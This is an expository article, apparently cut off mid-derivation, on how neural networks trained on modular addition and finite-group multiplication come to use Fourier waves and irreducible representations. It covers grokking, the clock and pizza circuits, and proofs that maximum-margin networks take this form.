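# Deriving the circuits of modular arithmetic and group multiplication networks from margin maximization

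## The tasks, the networks and the terms

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where five hours after nine is two. Since 2022 researchers have used it as a test case for understanding neural networks. The task is small enough to know completely, yet the weights of a network trained on it are still hard to interpret. One group of researchers analyzed trained networks and found that they compute the sum with cosine and sine waves. Another group proved that any network that separates right answers from wrong ones by the widest margin for the size of its weights must use the same waves. Both findings have counterparts for multiplication in finite groups, where irreducible representations, which generalize the waves, take their place.

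### The two tasks

Fix a whole number p, usually a prime. The residues are the numbers 0 to p − 1, and modular addition is the task of predicting (a + b) mod p, the remainder of a + b on division by p, from a and b. For p = 5 the whole task fits in a small table:

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
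| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Experiments use larger tables, such as p = 113, which has 12,769 entries.

A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an identity element that leaves every element unchanged under multiplication, and an inverse for every element. The residues mod p form a group, called the cyclic group of order p, when "multiplication" means addition mod p. The group multiplication task is to predict the product ab of two elements a and b of a finite group, so modular addition is this task for the cyclic group.

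The smallest group in which order matters consists of the six ways to rearrange three objects. Call them e (leave everything), r (move each object one place along, the last one to the front), r² (do that twice), and the swaps s12, s13 and s23, named by the places they exchange. With ab meaning "first b, then a", the table is:

| a \ b | e | r | r² | s12 | s13 | s23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
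| **e** | e | r | r² | s12 | s13 | s23 |
| **r** | r | r² | e | s13 | s23 | s12 |
| **r²** | r² | e | r | s23 | s12 | s13 |
| **s12** | s12 | s23 | s13 | e | r² | r |
| **s13** | s13 | s12 | s23 | r | e | r² |
| **s23** | s23 | s13 | s12 | r² | r | e |

Here r·s12 is s13 but s12·r is s23. Most experiments use the permutations of five objects, a group of 120 elements known as S5.

### The network

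A network receives each input as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the element. This encoding doesn't indicate that 3 comes after 2, or that r² is r applied twice, so the network has to learn all such structure from the table.

The theory concerns one very plain network, which Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. It has one hidden layer and no bias terms. Each neuron carries three lists of weights, u, v and w, with one number per group element in each list. Multiplying a list by a one-hot vector just picks out one entry, so on inputs a and b the neuron adds u_a to v_b, squares the sum, and multiplies the whole list w by the result. The network adds up its neurons:

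f(a, b) = sum over neurons of (u_a + v_b)² w

The network outputs one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. Its answer is the element with the highest logit. Squaring mixes the two inputs because (u_a + v_b)² expands to u_a² + 2u_a v_b + v_b², where only the middle term depends on both a and b.

Many of the networks that researchers have reverse-engineered use the ReLU activation, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The quadratic activation is a simplification. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023), a plain-language account of the same work, reports that the weights become periodic with either activation but are pure waves only with the quadratic one.

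### Loss, scale and margin

Training starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a little in the direction that lowers a loss. The usual loss here is cross-entropy. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. Morwani and colleagues instead add to the loss a small penalty on the norm of the weights, which has a similar effect.

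The quadratic network is homogeneous. If every weight grows by a factor c, the squared part grows by c² and the list w by c, so the output grows by c³. In general a homogeneous network's output grows by c to the power ν, and here ν = 3. The margin is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of a wrong answer, taken at the worst example in the data. A positive margin means that every answer is right. But its size depends on the scale of the weights, as two lines of arithmetic show:

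- Weights of norm 1, worst example scoring 0.5 for the right answer and 0.3 for the best wrong one: margin 0.2.
- The same weights doubled, norm 2, scores 4.0 and 2.4: margin 1.6, which is 2³ × 0.2.

The second network gives exactly the same answers as the first, but its loss is lower. If there were only two possible answers, the probability of the right one would be 0.55 in the first network and 0.83 in the second. The normalized margin, which is the margin after rescaling the weights to norm 1, removes this effect of scale. It is 0.2 for both networks. A maximum-margin network has the largest normalized margin its architecture allows. Equivalently, it reaches a given margin with the smallest possible weight norm.

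That definition doesn't specify a norm, and the choice of norm can change which network maximizes the margin. For the quadratic network, Morwani and colleagues use the L2,3 norm, which is calculated by cubing the Euclidean norm of each neuron's weights, adding the cubes and taking the cube root of the sum. For two neurons with norms 1 and 2, this gives the cube root of 9, about 2.08. The cube matches the network because doubling a neuron's weights multiplies its contribution to the output by eight.

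Many weight settings can fit the same data equally well. A training method's tendency to reach some of them rather than others is called its implicit bias. The bias that matters most here is the tendency toward large margins.

### Waves on the residues

A neuron's list u assigns a number to each residue, so we can plot it and check whether it looks like a wave. For p = 5, the cosine wave of frequency 1 takes the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, and that of frequency 2 takes 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81. Frequencies 3 and 4 add nothing new, because their cosines are the same as those of frequencies 2 and 1, and their sines differ only in sign. An odd p therefore has (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies apart from the constant, which is 2 for p = 5 and 35 for p = 71.

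Every list of p numbers is a sum of a constant and such waves. The discrete Fourier transform computes how much of each frequency the list contains. For a list f and a frequency j it is

F(j) = sum over k from 0 to p − 1 of f(k) · exp(−2πi·jk/p)

where i is the square root of −1. If f is a pure wave of frequency 1, then F is zero except at j = 1 and at its mirror image p − 1. A one-hot list is the opposite extreme: F(j) has absolute value 1 at every j, so no frequency stands out.

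A Fourier feature is a weight pattern that is a cosine or sine wave over the residues. In a single-frequency neuron, u, v and w are all waves of the same frequency. Waves suit this task because a shift along the residues changes only their phase. For example, adding 3 to a residue shifts the phase of a wave of a given frequency by a fixed angle.

### Subgroups, cosets and irreducible representations

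Two other notions serve a similar purpose for other groups, which have no row of residues to draw a wave on. The first is the subgroup, a subset that is a group in its own right. Among the permutations of three objects, {e, r, r²} is a subgroup, and so is {e, s12}. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element of the group gives a coset. The cosets of {e, r, r²} are the subgroup itself and the set of the three swaps.

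The result of multiplying {e, s12} by other elements depends on the side. Multiplying from the left gives {e, s12}, {r, s13} and {r², s23}, which sort the permutations by where the third object goes. Multiplying from the right gives {e, s12}, {r, s23} and {r², s13}, which sort them by which object lands in third place. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) bases its account of trained networks on this kind of sorting. Addition modulo a prime has no counterpart to it, because the only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group.

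The second notion is the representation, which assigns a matrix R(g) to each group element g so that R(a)R(b) = R(ab). For example, the permutations of three objects can be represented by the 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle the coordinates of a vector. This representation splits into two smaller ones because every shuffle leaves vectors of the form (x, x, x) unchanged and maps the plane perpendicular to them to itself. In that plane, the group acts as the symmetries of an equilateral triangle, with r as a turn by 120 degrees and the swaps as reflections. No line in the plane is mapped to itself by all six permutations, so the representation on the plane does not split further and is called an irreducible representation, or irrep.

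The group has two more irreps, both made of 1 × 1 matrices. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every element. The sign irrep assigns 1 to e, r and r² and −1 to the swaps. This respects multiplication because the product of two swaps is always e, r or r².

The character of a representation is the trace of its matrix (the sum of the diagonal entries) as a function of the group element. For this group the characters are:

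| Irrep | e | r and r² | the three swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Triangle (2 × 2) | 2 | −1 | 0 |

No entry in a row exceeds the entry under e. This holds for every finite group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) show in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the character of a d × d real representation is at most d, and equals d only where the matrix is the identity. A large character can therefore indicate that two group elements multiply to the identity.

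Each entry of an irrep's matrices also gives a list of numbers, one per group element. The three irreps above give 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 such lists, all at right angles to one another, so every list of six numbers is a weighted sum of them. Writing a list as such a sum is the group version of the Fourier transform, and for the cyclic group it is the ordinary Fourier transform. For odd p, the cyclic group's irreps over the real numbers are the trivial one and, for each frequency k, the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate the plane by the angle 2πkx/p for the residue x. The entries of these matrices are the Fourier waves cos(2πkx/p) and ±sin(2πkx/p), and the character at frequency k is 2cos(2πkx/p).

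### Grokking

These tasks became popular because of an odd training curve. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on a random part of a table of operations on abstract symbols, then tested them on the rest. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table for training. The network got nearly all training examples right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the held-out half until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy there came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this grokking, meaning generalization that arrives long after the network has fitted its training data.

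The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. For products in S5, with 25 to 30 percent of the table as training data, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. On some tables the networks never generalized. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorized the training data, even with 95 percent of the entries.

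Weight decay helped more than nearly any other intervention Power and colleagues tried, and needed less than half as much data as most of the others. But the network in the division run generalized without it, because they had switched it off to show how late generalization can come. That result is awkward for any explanation that relies on explicit weight decay alone.

They also plotted the output weights of some trained networks in two dimensions. For modular addition, the points obtained by repeatedly adding 8 formed a ring. For S5, the permutations fell into clusters that were each a coset. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) later produced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, though in a weaker form and with a somewhat non-standard set-up.

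### How the network computes, and why it computes that way

A correct answer reveals little about the method used to get it. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a clock, where someone who knows that five hours after nine is two may have counted up, added and subtracted twelve, remembered the fact, or pictured the hour hand turning. To learn which method a trained network uses, researchers study its circuit, the part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. This is the work of mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers examine a network's weights and delete components to see what stops working. They can disagree about the results even for networks this small. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks trained on S5 multiply the matrices of irreps, while Stander and colleagues studied the same architecture on the same group and concluded that the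 networks use cosets. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed and used it to partly reconcile the two interpretations.

Even if that question were settled, it would still be unclear why training produced this circuit, since others fit the data just as well. Morwani and colleagues give an explicit alternative for the quadratic network, a lookup table that uses two neurons for each pair (a, b). In both neurons, u is 1 at a. In the first, v is 1 at b and w is 1/4 at the correct answer. In the second, v is −1 at b and w is −1/4 at the correct answer. All other entries are zero. On the input (a, b), the two neurons contribute 2²/4 and 0, so the correct answer scores 1. On any other input, their contributions cancel. The network is therefore correct on the entire table, and its weights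 have no preferred frequency because they are one-hot up to sign and scale.

So neither the task nor the squaring requires a network to use waves. However, this example needs 2p² neurons, or 10,082 for p = 71, and the network that Morwani and colleagues trained on that task had 500. The example therefore shows that a wide enough network with this architecture can solve the task without waves, but not that the network they trained could have used this particular solution.

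Accuracy can't explain the preference for waves either. A lookup table of the training pairs gets all of them right and fails only on pairs outside the training set. In the modular addition experiments of Morwani and colleagues, the training data is the full table, so a lookup table would make no errors, yet the trained networks still use waves. Their explanation is that the lookup table has a smaller normalized margin than the network built from waves. This is a theorem about which network has the largest margin, and whether gradient descent reaches that network is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

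## The algorithm found inside modular addition networks

On a clock face, adding hours means adding angles, and trained networks turn out to use a version of this. Pick a frequency k and give every possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of full turns, which here means that k(a + b − c) is a multiple of p. If p is prime and k is between 1 and p − 1, this happens only when c is (a + b) mod p, so the correct answer always has the highest score.

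Take p = 7, a = 3, b = 6 and k = 1. The sum is 9, which leaves remainder 2, and the seven scores are:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The correct answer leads by 0.38. That lead shrinks quickly as p grows, and for p = 113 it is only 0.0015. Choosing a different k only changes which wrong answers come close, but adding the scores from several frequencies widens the lead. For p = 7, the sum over k = 1, 2 and 3 is 3 at the correct answer and −0.5 at each of the six others.

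Trigonometric identities break the score into steps that a network can carry out. With ω = 2πk/p, they are:

- cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc)
- cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)
- sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb)

An output layer can easily compute the top line, because cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) can be fixed weights. The other two lines are harder because they multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. Much of the later disagreement is about how networks compute those products.

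### The circuit in a one-layer transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this computation by reverse-engineering a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of all pairs, and it generalized to the rest after around 10,000 passes through the training data. The embedding turns each residue into 128 numbers. An attention layer then mixes the embeddings of a and b, with weights that can depend on the inputs. The result goes through 512 ReLU neurons, and an output map turns their activations into 113 logits.

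Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a non-negligible size in the embedding. Five of them mattered in the rest of the network: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The output map consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, the cosine and sine of each of these key frequencies. The remainder was below 0.55 percent of the map's norm. Nanda and colleagues then measured the neurons' output along the ten corresponding directions and found the products in the trigonometric identities. For the cosine at frequency 14, they got 44.6 cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − 43.6 sin(ωa) sin(ωb), which is very nearly a multiple of cos(ω(a + b)). In each direction, a single term in a + b explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variance.

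A network could contain such waves without using them, so the researchers also replaced or deleted parts of the network and measured the loss again. One ablation used the 433 of 512 neurons for which a simple formula in one frequency explains over 85 percent of the variance in activation.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
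| Keep only the cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)) parts of the activations | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten output directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete the ten output directions | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. The evidence is strong because the waves are both necessary and sufficient. The loss even falls when only the waves remain, which suggests that the rest of the network was mostly noise by then, not a second mechanism. Nanda and colleagues based two progress measures, restricted and excluded loss, on ablations of this kind and used them to divide training into three phases.

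Five frequencies are also enough for the correct answer to score well above every wrong one. If the network weighted them equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 2.59.

The analysis left open how the ReLU neurons help to make the products. For neurons that square their input, ordinary algebra gives a complete answer.

### How quadratic neurons produce the score

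Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights by hand that solve the task in the quadratic network. Each neuron gets three waves of the same frequency, with phases φ1, φ2 and φ3:

u_a = cos(ωa + φ1), v_b = cos(ωb + φ2), w_c = cos(ωc + φ3)

Call the three angles A, B and C. The neuron then adds (cos A + cos B)² cos C to the logit of c. The square expands to

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

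Multiplying by cos C splits each of the four cosines into two, which gives nine terms:

- ½ cos(A + B − C)
- ½ cos(A + B + C) + ½ cos(A − B − C) + ½ cos(A − B + C)
- ¼ cos(2A − C) + ¼ cos(2A + C) + ¼ cos(2B − C) + ¼ cos(2B + C)
- cos C

Only the term ½ cos(A + B − C) is useful. Gromov sets φ3 = φ1 + φ2, so the phases in this term cancel, leaving ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is half the score we want. Every other term still has a phase, such as φ1 − φ2 in cos(2A − C) and 2φ1 in cos(A − B + C). So if many neurons share a frequency but have different φ1 and φ2, their useful terms add up while the others average out. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) gives the same derivation.

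Gromov draws the phases at random, so the cancellation is approximate and improves with width. With well-chosen phases, eight neurons per frequency are enough to make it exact. Let φ1 be 0° or 90° and φ2 be 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and take every combination. In the example with p = 7, a = 3, b = 6 and k = 1, two neurons have each value of φ3, and their squares add up as follows:

| φ3 | Position of the peak of w | Sum of the two squares |
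|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1.55 |
| 90° | 5.25 | 0.05 |
| 180° | 3.5 | 2.45 |
| 270° | 1.75 | 3.95 |

A single neuron can't solve the task, because it only multiplies a fixed wave w by a number that is never negative. The inputs change the height of its contribution but not where it peaks. But the eight neurons' contributions add up to a wave of height 4 that peaks at exactly 2, the correct answer, although none of the eight peaks there. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of cancellation as majority voting.

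Gromov also trained networks of this form, using plain gradient descent on a squared-error loss with no weight decay. In the trained weights, φ1 + φ2 − φ3 clustered strongly around zero. The trained networks reached full accuracy at smaller widths than the hand-written weights with random phases did, presumably because training can adjust the phases to cancel better. In Gromov's experiments, the same hand-written weights also worked with ReLU neurons if the network was wider, but Gromov did not prove this. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, object that finding roughly single-frequency weights doesn't establish that a trained network follows the formula. The objection is fair, and ablations like those of Nanda and colleagues are one way to answer it.

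A complication arises if the network has to treat a and b alike, so that φ1 = φ2. Then cos(2A − C) and cos(2B − C) lose their phases too and no longer cancel. Together with the useful term they add up, per neuron, to

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b − c))

The correct answer still scores highest, but its lead now depends on the distance between a and b and disappears when they are on opposite sides of the circle. Summed over all frequencies, the same terms give a large peak at a + b and smaller false peaks at 2a and 2b. He et al., whose networks do share their input weights, prove that such a network approximates a "flawed indicator function" of the correct answer.

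### Clocks and pizzas

A similar factor that depends on a − b appeared in transformers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to mix a and b equally. They concluded that the two versions use different algorithms, although both start by placing the residues on a circle.

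The clock algorithm comes from Nanda and colleagues. It combines the points for a and b into a new point on the circle, at the angle ω(a + b), and its logits are cos(ω(a + b − c)). This requires multiplication, which ordinary attention can provide because it multiplies embeddings by weights that depend on the inputs.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The average lies inside the circle, on the line through the center at angle ω(a + b)/2, and its distance from the center is |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|. All pairs with the same sum lie on the same line, so it's enough to work out which line the average is on. Both ends of the line stand for the same answer, and for this reason the pizza needs an absolute value where the clock needs a product. ReLU neurons can easily provide one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One way to get from the half angle t = ω(a + b)/2 to the full angle is the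 approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The resulting logits are

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

This formula is the same as the one for the quadratic network with shared phases, except that an absolute value replaces the square, and it has the same weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so the average of their positions is the center. The average for 2 and 8 is also the center, so the network can't distinguish the two pairs even though their sums differ.

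In the network with fixed attention, Zhong and colleagues reduced the embedding to one circle at a time and compared the logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance and the clock formula 75 percent. Accuracy was 32.8 percent with one circle and 91.4 percent with the three main circles together. The embedding also contained three fainter circles at twice the main frequencies. Doubling the frequency puts opposite points next to each other, so these circles work best on the pairs where the main ones fail.

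Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention gradually. Networks with weak attention learned the pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention learned the clock algorithm. The transition was fairly sharp and occurred at stronger attention in wider networks. But by their strict test, only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 percent. Some of the others had embeddings shaped like lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the algorithms of these networks for later study.

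It's now doubtful that trained networks use the clock in its textbook form. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) looked at the numbers that reach the hidden layer after attention. A clock should produce a ring there, with one point for each sum. In networks with ordinary attention, they instead found the filled disc that the pizza algorithm produces, even in a network from Zhong and colleagues' collection that was supposed to be a clock. They saw the same pattern across hundreds of training runs. The disc appears when the two inputs have equal phases. In networks that keep the embeddings of a and b separate, the phases vary independently and the points form a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). The disc is a projection of that torus, so they treat both shapes as cases of one algorithm.

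Zhong and colleagues did measure differences in the logits, but those differences are therefore weak evidence for a separate circuit. A closer look at the ReLU layer weakens that evidence further.

### ReLU neurons as numerical integration

Yip and colleagues worked out what the ReLU layer does in transformers with fixed attention. They found that each neuron's output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase, which is Gromov's rule with φ1 = φ2. They also found that the phases of neurons with the same frequency are spread roughly evenly around the circle. A sum over evenly spaced phases approximates an integral, and this particular integral has a simple value:

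∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

So each neuron acts as one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. The pizza factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| multiplies the whole sum. The estimate would be exact with infinitely many evenly spaced neurons. The error was between 3 and 5 percent in the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, which used the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 modulo 59.

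Yip and colleagues also used the explanation to prove upper limits on the error from the weights alone, which ranged from 48 to 70 percent. Any limit below 100 percent shows that the explanation captures something real, but these are far above the measured error of 5 percent, and they say they don't fully understand how the rectangles' errors offset each other. Of 151 networks trained from different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all their neurons (ignoring those dominated by a constant). Within those 100, the measured errors were below 10 percent for 82 percent of the frequencies.

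Unexpectedly, the complete logits of their main network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with R² values (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 and 0.86, although its attention was fixed. The cause was a small second wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. Its contribution is proportional to −cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b − c)), which helps the correct answer most where a and b are opposite and the pizza algorithm fails. Zhong and colleagues had thought that the doubled frequencies played no significant part in the final predictions, though the rise from 91.4 percent accuracy with three circles to 100 percent with all six already suggested otherwise. So a pizza algorithm with a correction can produce clock-like logits, and describing neurons by a single frequency leaves out a small component that contributes to the correct answer.

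### A common description in terms of cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a more abstract description that covers all these variants. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that if a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders on division by those numbers determine the answer. For example, the only number modulo 15 that leaves 2 on division by 3 and 4 on division by 5 is 14. Each remainder picks out a coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and the answer is the only number in all of the cosets.

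A prime modulus has no such factors, so McCracken and colleagues use approximate cosets instead. With modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 has the same value at any two residues that are six apart, so a neuron with that wave responds to whole cosets. With modulus 67, 11 × 6 is one short of the modulus, so residues six apart get nearly equal values. A run of residues spaced this way is an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and several frequencies together identify the answer.

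They also prove how many frequencies this takes. Suppose the network draws m frequencies at random and adds up their cosines with equal weight. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For an even chance (ρ = ½) and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for n = 113 and twelve for n = 1,000,000. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number of frequencies they counted in trained networks grew in the same way.

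How much this description unifies is debatable. For a prime modulus, an approximate coset is little more than the set of residues where a wave is high, so the description fits almost any network built from waves. It also doesn't explain how the neurons compute the products. Composite moduli provide better evidence. With n = 66, which has exact cosets, all the architectures McCracken and colleagues trained tended to prefer the frequencies that produce them. They conjecture that the same description extends to other groups, where Stander and colleagues had found circuits built from exact cosets, but they didn't test it on groups between the cyclic and permutation groups.

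Neurons in the first hidden layer were close to simple waves in nearly all the networks they trained, with or without attention. An embedding that doesn't look like a circle may therefore still be used in the same kind of computation.

### What an explanation has to account for

Any account of why training produces this algorithm has to explain several regularities:

- Most neurons have one dominant frequency, and it is the same in their input and output weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports this for a generalized form of modular addition as well. There is a limit, though. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency, so training on this task does not force the pattern by itself.
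- The output phase is the sum of the two input phases, or twice the input phase where both inputs share their weights.
- Neurons with the same frequency have phases spread around the circle. In the networks of He and colleagues, which had 512 ReLU neurons and p = 23, all neurons also had nearly the same size.
- The number of frequencies depends on the architecture. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs use all of them, while adding a trainable embedding or another layer cuts the number to a handful. They don't know why.
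- The waves appear under very different conditions: with ReLU or quadratic neurons, with or without attention, with cross-entropy or squared error, and with or without weight decay. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) adds recurrent networks, which read their inputs one after another, and confirms by intervening on the weights that their accuracy depends on the waves.

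## How a maximum-margin network is identified and proved optimal

Morwani and colleagues explain these regularities by the margin, but proving that a particular network has the largest margin looks hard. With 500 neurons and p = 71, the network has 106,500 weights, and its margin depends on the worst of 5,041 examples. The problem is also not convex in the weights, so a numerical search could stop at a local optimum without anyone noticing. Morwani and colleagues instead guess the answer and then give a short proof that no network has a larger margin.

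### From a small penalty to the largest margin

The link between the penalty and the margin is a theorem that Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, proved for homogeneous networks of any depth and width. Write θ for all the weights together and consider the regularized loss

average cross-entropy + λ‖θ‖^r

where ‖θ‖ is any norm, r is any fixed positive power and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that some choice of weights gets every training example right. Then, as λ goes to zero, the normalized margin of the global minimizer converges to γ\*, the normalized margin of a maximum-margin network.

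The proof is a comparison at equal norm. A weak penalty lets the weights grow, and growth pays, because a positive margin at norm 1 becomes N^ν times as large at norm N. So the norm N of the minimizer goes to infinity as λ goes to zero. Now take a maximum-margin network and rescale it to the same norm N. Both networks pay the same penalty, so the minimizer's cross-entropy can't be the higher of the two. But at large N the cross-entropy depends almost entirely on the worst examples and shrinks roughly like exp(−N^ν × normalized margin). With n examples and l possible answers, this leaves room for a gap of at most about

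γ\* − γ_λ ≲ ln(n(l − 1)) / N^ν

where γ_λ is the minimizer's normalized margin. For four examples, two answers and ν = 3, the gap is at most about 0.011 once the norm reaches 5.

This result applies to global minimizers, but Wei and colleagues also give a version for approximate ones. If λ is suitably small and the regularized loss is within a factor α ≤ 2 of its minimum, the normalized margin is at least γ\*/(10α^(ν/r)). For α = 2 and r = ν, this bound is a twentieth of the maximum margin, which is far too loose to determine what the weights look like.

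In the limit, however, the theorem does constrain the weights. The margin depends continuously on the weights, so the rescaled minimizers must approach the set of networks that attain γ\*. If every maximum-margin network has a certain structure, the minimizers must approach that structure too. The proof therefore has to describe all maximum-margin networks, not just find one.

### A game between weights and examples

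By definition, γ\* is the largest value, over all weights of norm at most 1, of the margin at the worst example. It makes no difference if we replace "the worst example" by "the worst probability distribution over examples", since an average can't be lower than its smallest entry. So

γ\* = max over θ, min over q, of the expected margin of θ when q draws the examples

This is a game between two players. One chooses weights θ to make the expected margin large, and the other then chooses a distribution q to make it small. Morwani and colleagues look for a pair (θ\*, q\*) in which each choice is the best reply to the other:

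1. Given θ\*, no distribution has a lower expected margin than q\*. In other words, q\* gives positive probability only to examples where the margin of θ\* is smallest.
2. Given q\*, no weights of norm at most 1 have a higher expected margin than θ\*.

They call this a certificate pair, because its existence proves that θ\* is a maximum-margin network. Let θ be any rival. Then

worst margin of θ ≤ average margin of θ under q\* ≤ average margin of θ\* under q\* = worst margin of θ\*

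The first step holds because a minimum never exceeds an average. The next follows from condition 2, and the equality follows from condition 1. The proof works however the pair was found, so guessing it is allowed.

A single pair also constrains every other maximum-margin network. If another network has the same margin γ\* as θ\*, both inequalities above must be equalities for it. That network therefore also maximizes the average margin under q\*, and its margin is exactly γ\* on every example to which q\* gives positive probability. Any property proved for all maximizers of this average thus holds for all maximum-margin networks.

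### From whole networks to single neurons

The problem gets much easier once q is fixed. In a task with two possible answers, the margin is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, and each score is a sum over neurons. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the expected margin is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons. A neuron of norm c contributes c^ν times as much as the same neuron rescaled to norm 1. So it's enough to find the best neurons of norm 1 and then decide how large to make each of them, instead of optimizing all the weights at once.

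The whole method of Morwani and colleagues for two answers is then:

1. Guess q\*. They always guess the uniform distribution over the examples.
2. Find every neuron of norm 1 that maximizes the expected margin under this distribution.
3. Scale and combine these neurons so that every example has the same margin.

The guess relies on the symmetry of the data. In modular addition, for example, adding 1 to every a and to every answer leaves the addition table unchanged. Applying the same relabeling to a network only reorders its weights, so its norm stays the same. If such relabelings can turn any example into any other, no example is harder than the rest, and the uniform distribution is among the best choices for the player who wants a small margin.

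The combination step can still fail. A network may have too few neurons to balance the examples, and then the uniform distribution certifies nothing.

Morwani and colleagues point to one alternative proof method, used in earlier work by Bronstein and colleagues on ReLU networks that learn certain logical formulas. That proof shows that any network without the desired structure can be altered slightly to increase its margin. The certificate method avoids this step but requires a good guess.

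### Two-bit parity in full

The smallest interesting case is the parity of two bits. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is their product, which is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. Each neuron has two input weights, u₁ and u₂, and two output weights, w₊ for +1 and w₋ for −1. It squares the weighted sum of its inputs, so it adds (u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)²w₊ to the score for +1 and (u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)²w₋ to the score for −1.

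Let y = x₁x₂ be the correct answer. Because x₁² = x₂² = 1, the square is u₁² + u₂² + 2u₁u₂y. The neuron's contribution to the margin is this square times w₊ − w₋ if y = 1, and times w₋ − w₊ if y = −1. Both cases fit into one formula:

(w₊ − w₋) · [y(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂]

Under the uniform distribution, y is 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the first term averages to zero and the expected margin is

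2u₁u₂(w₊ − w₋)

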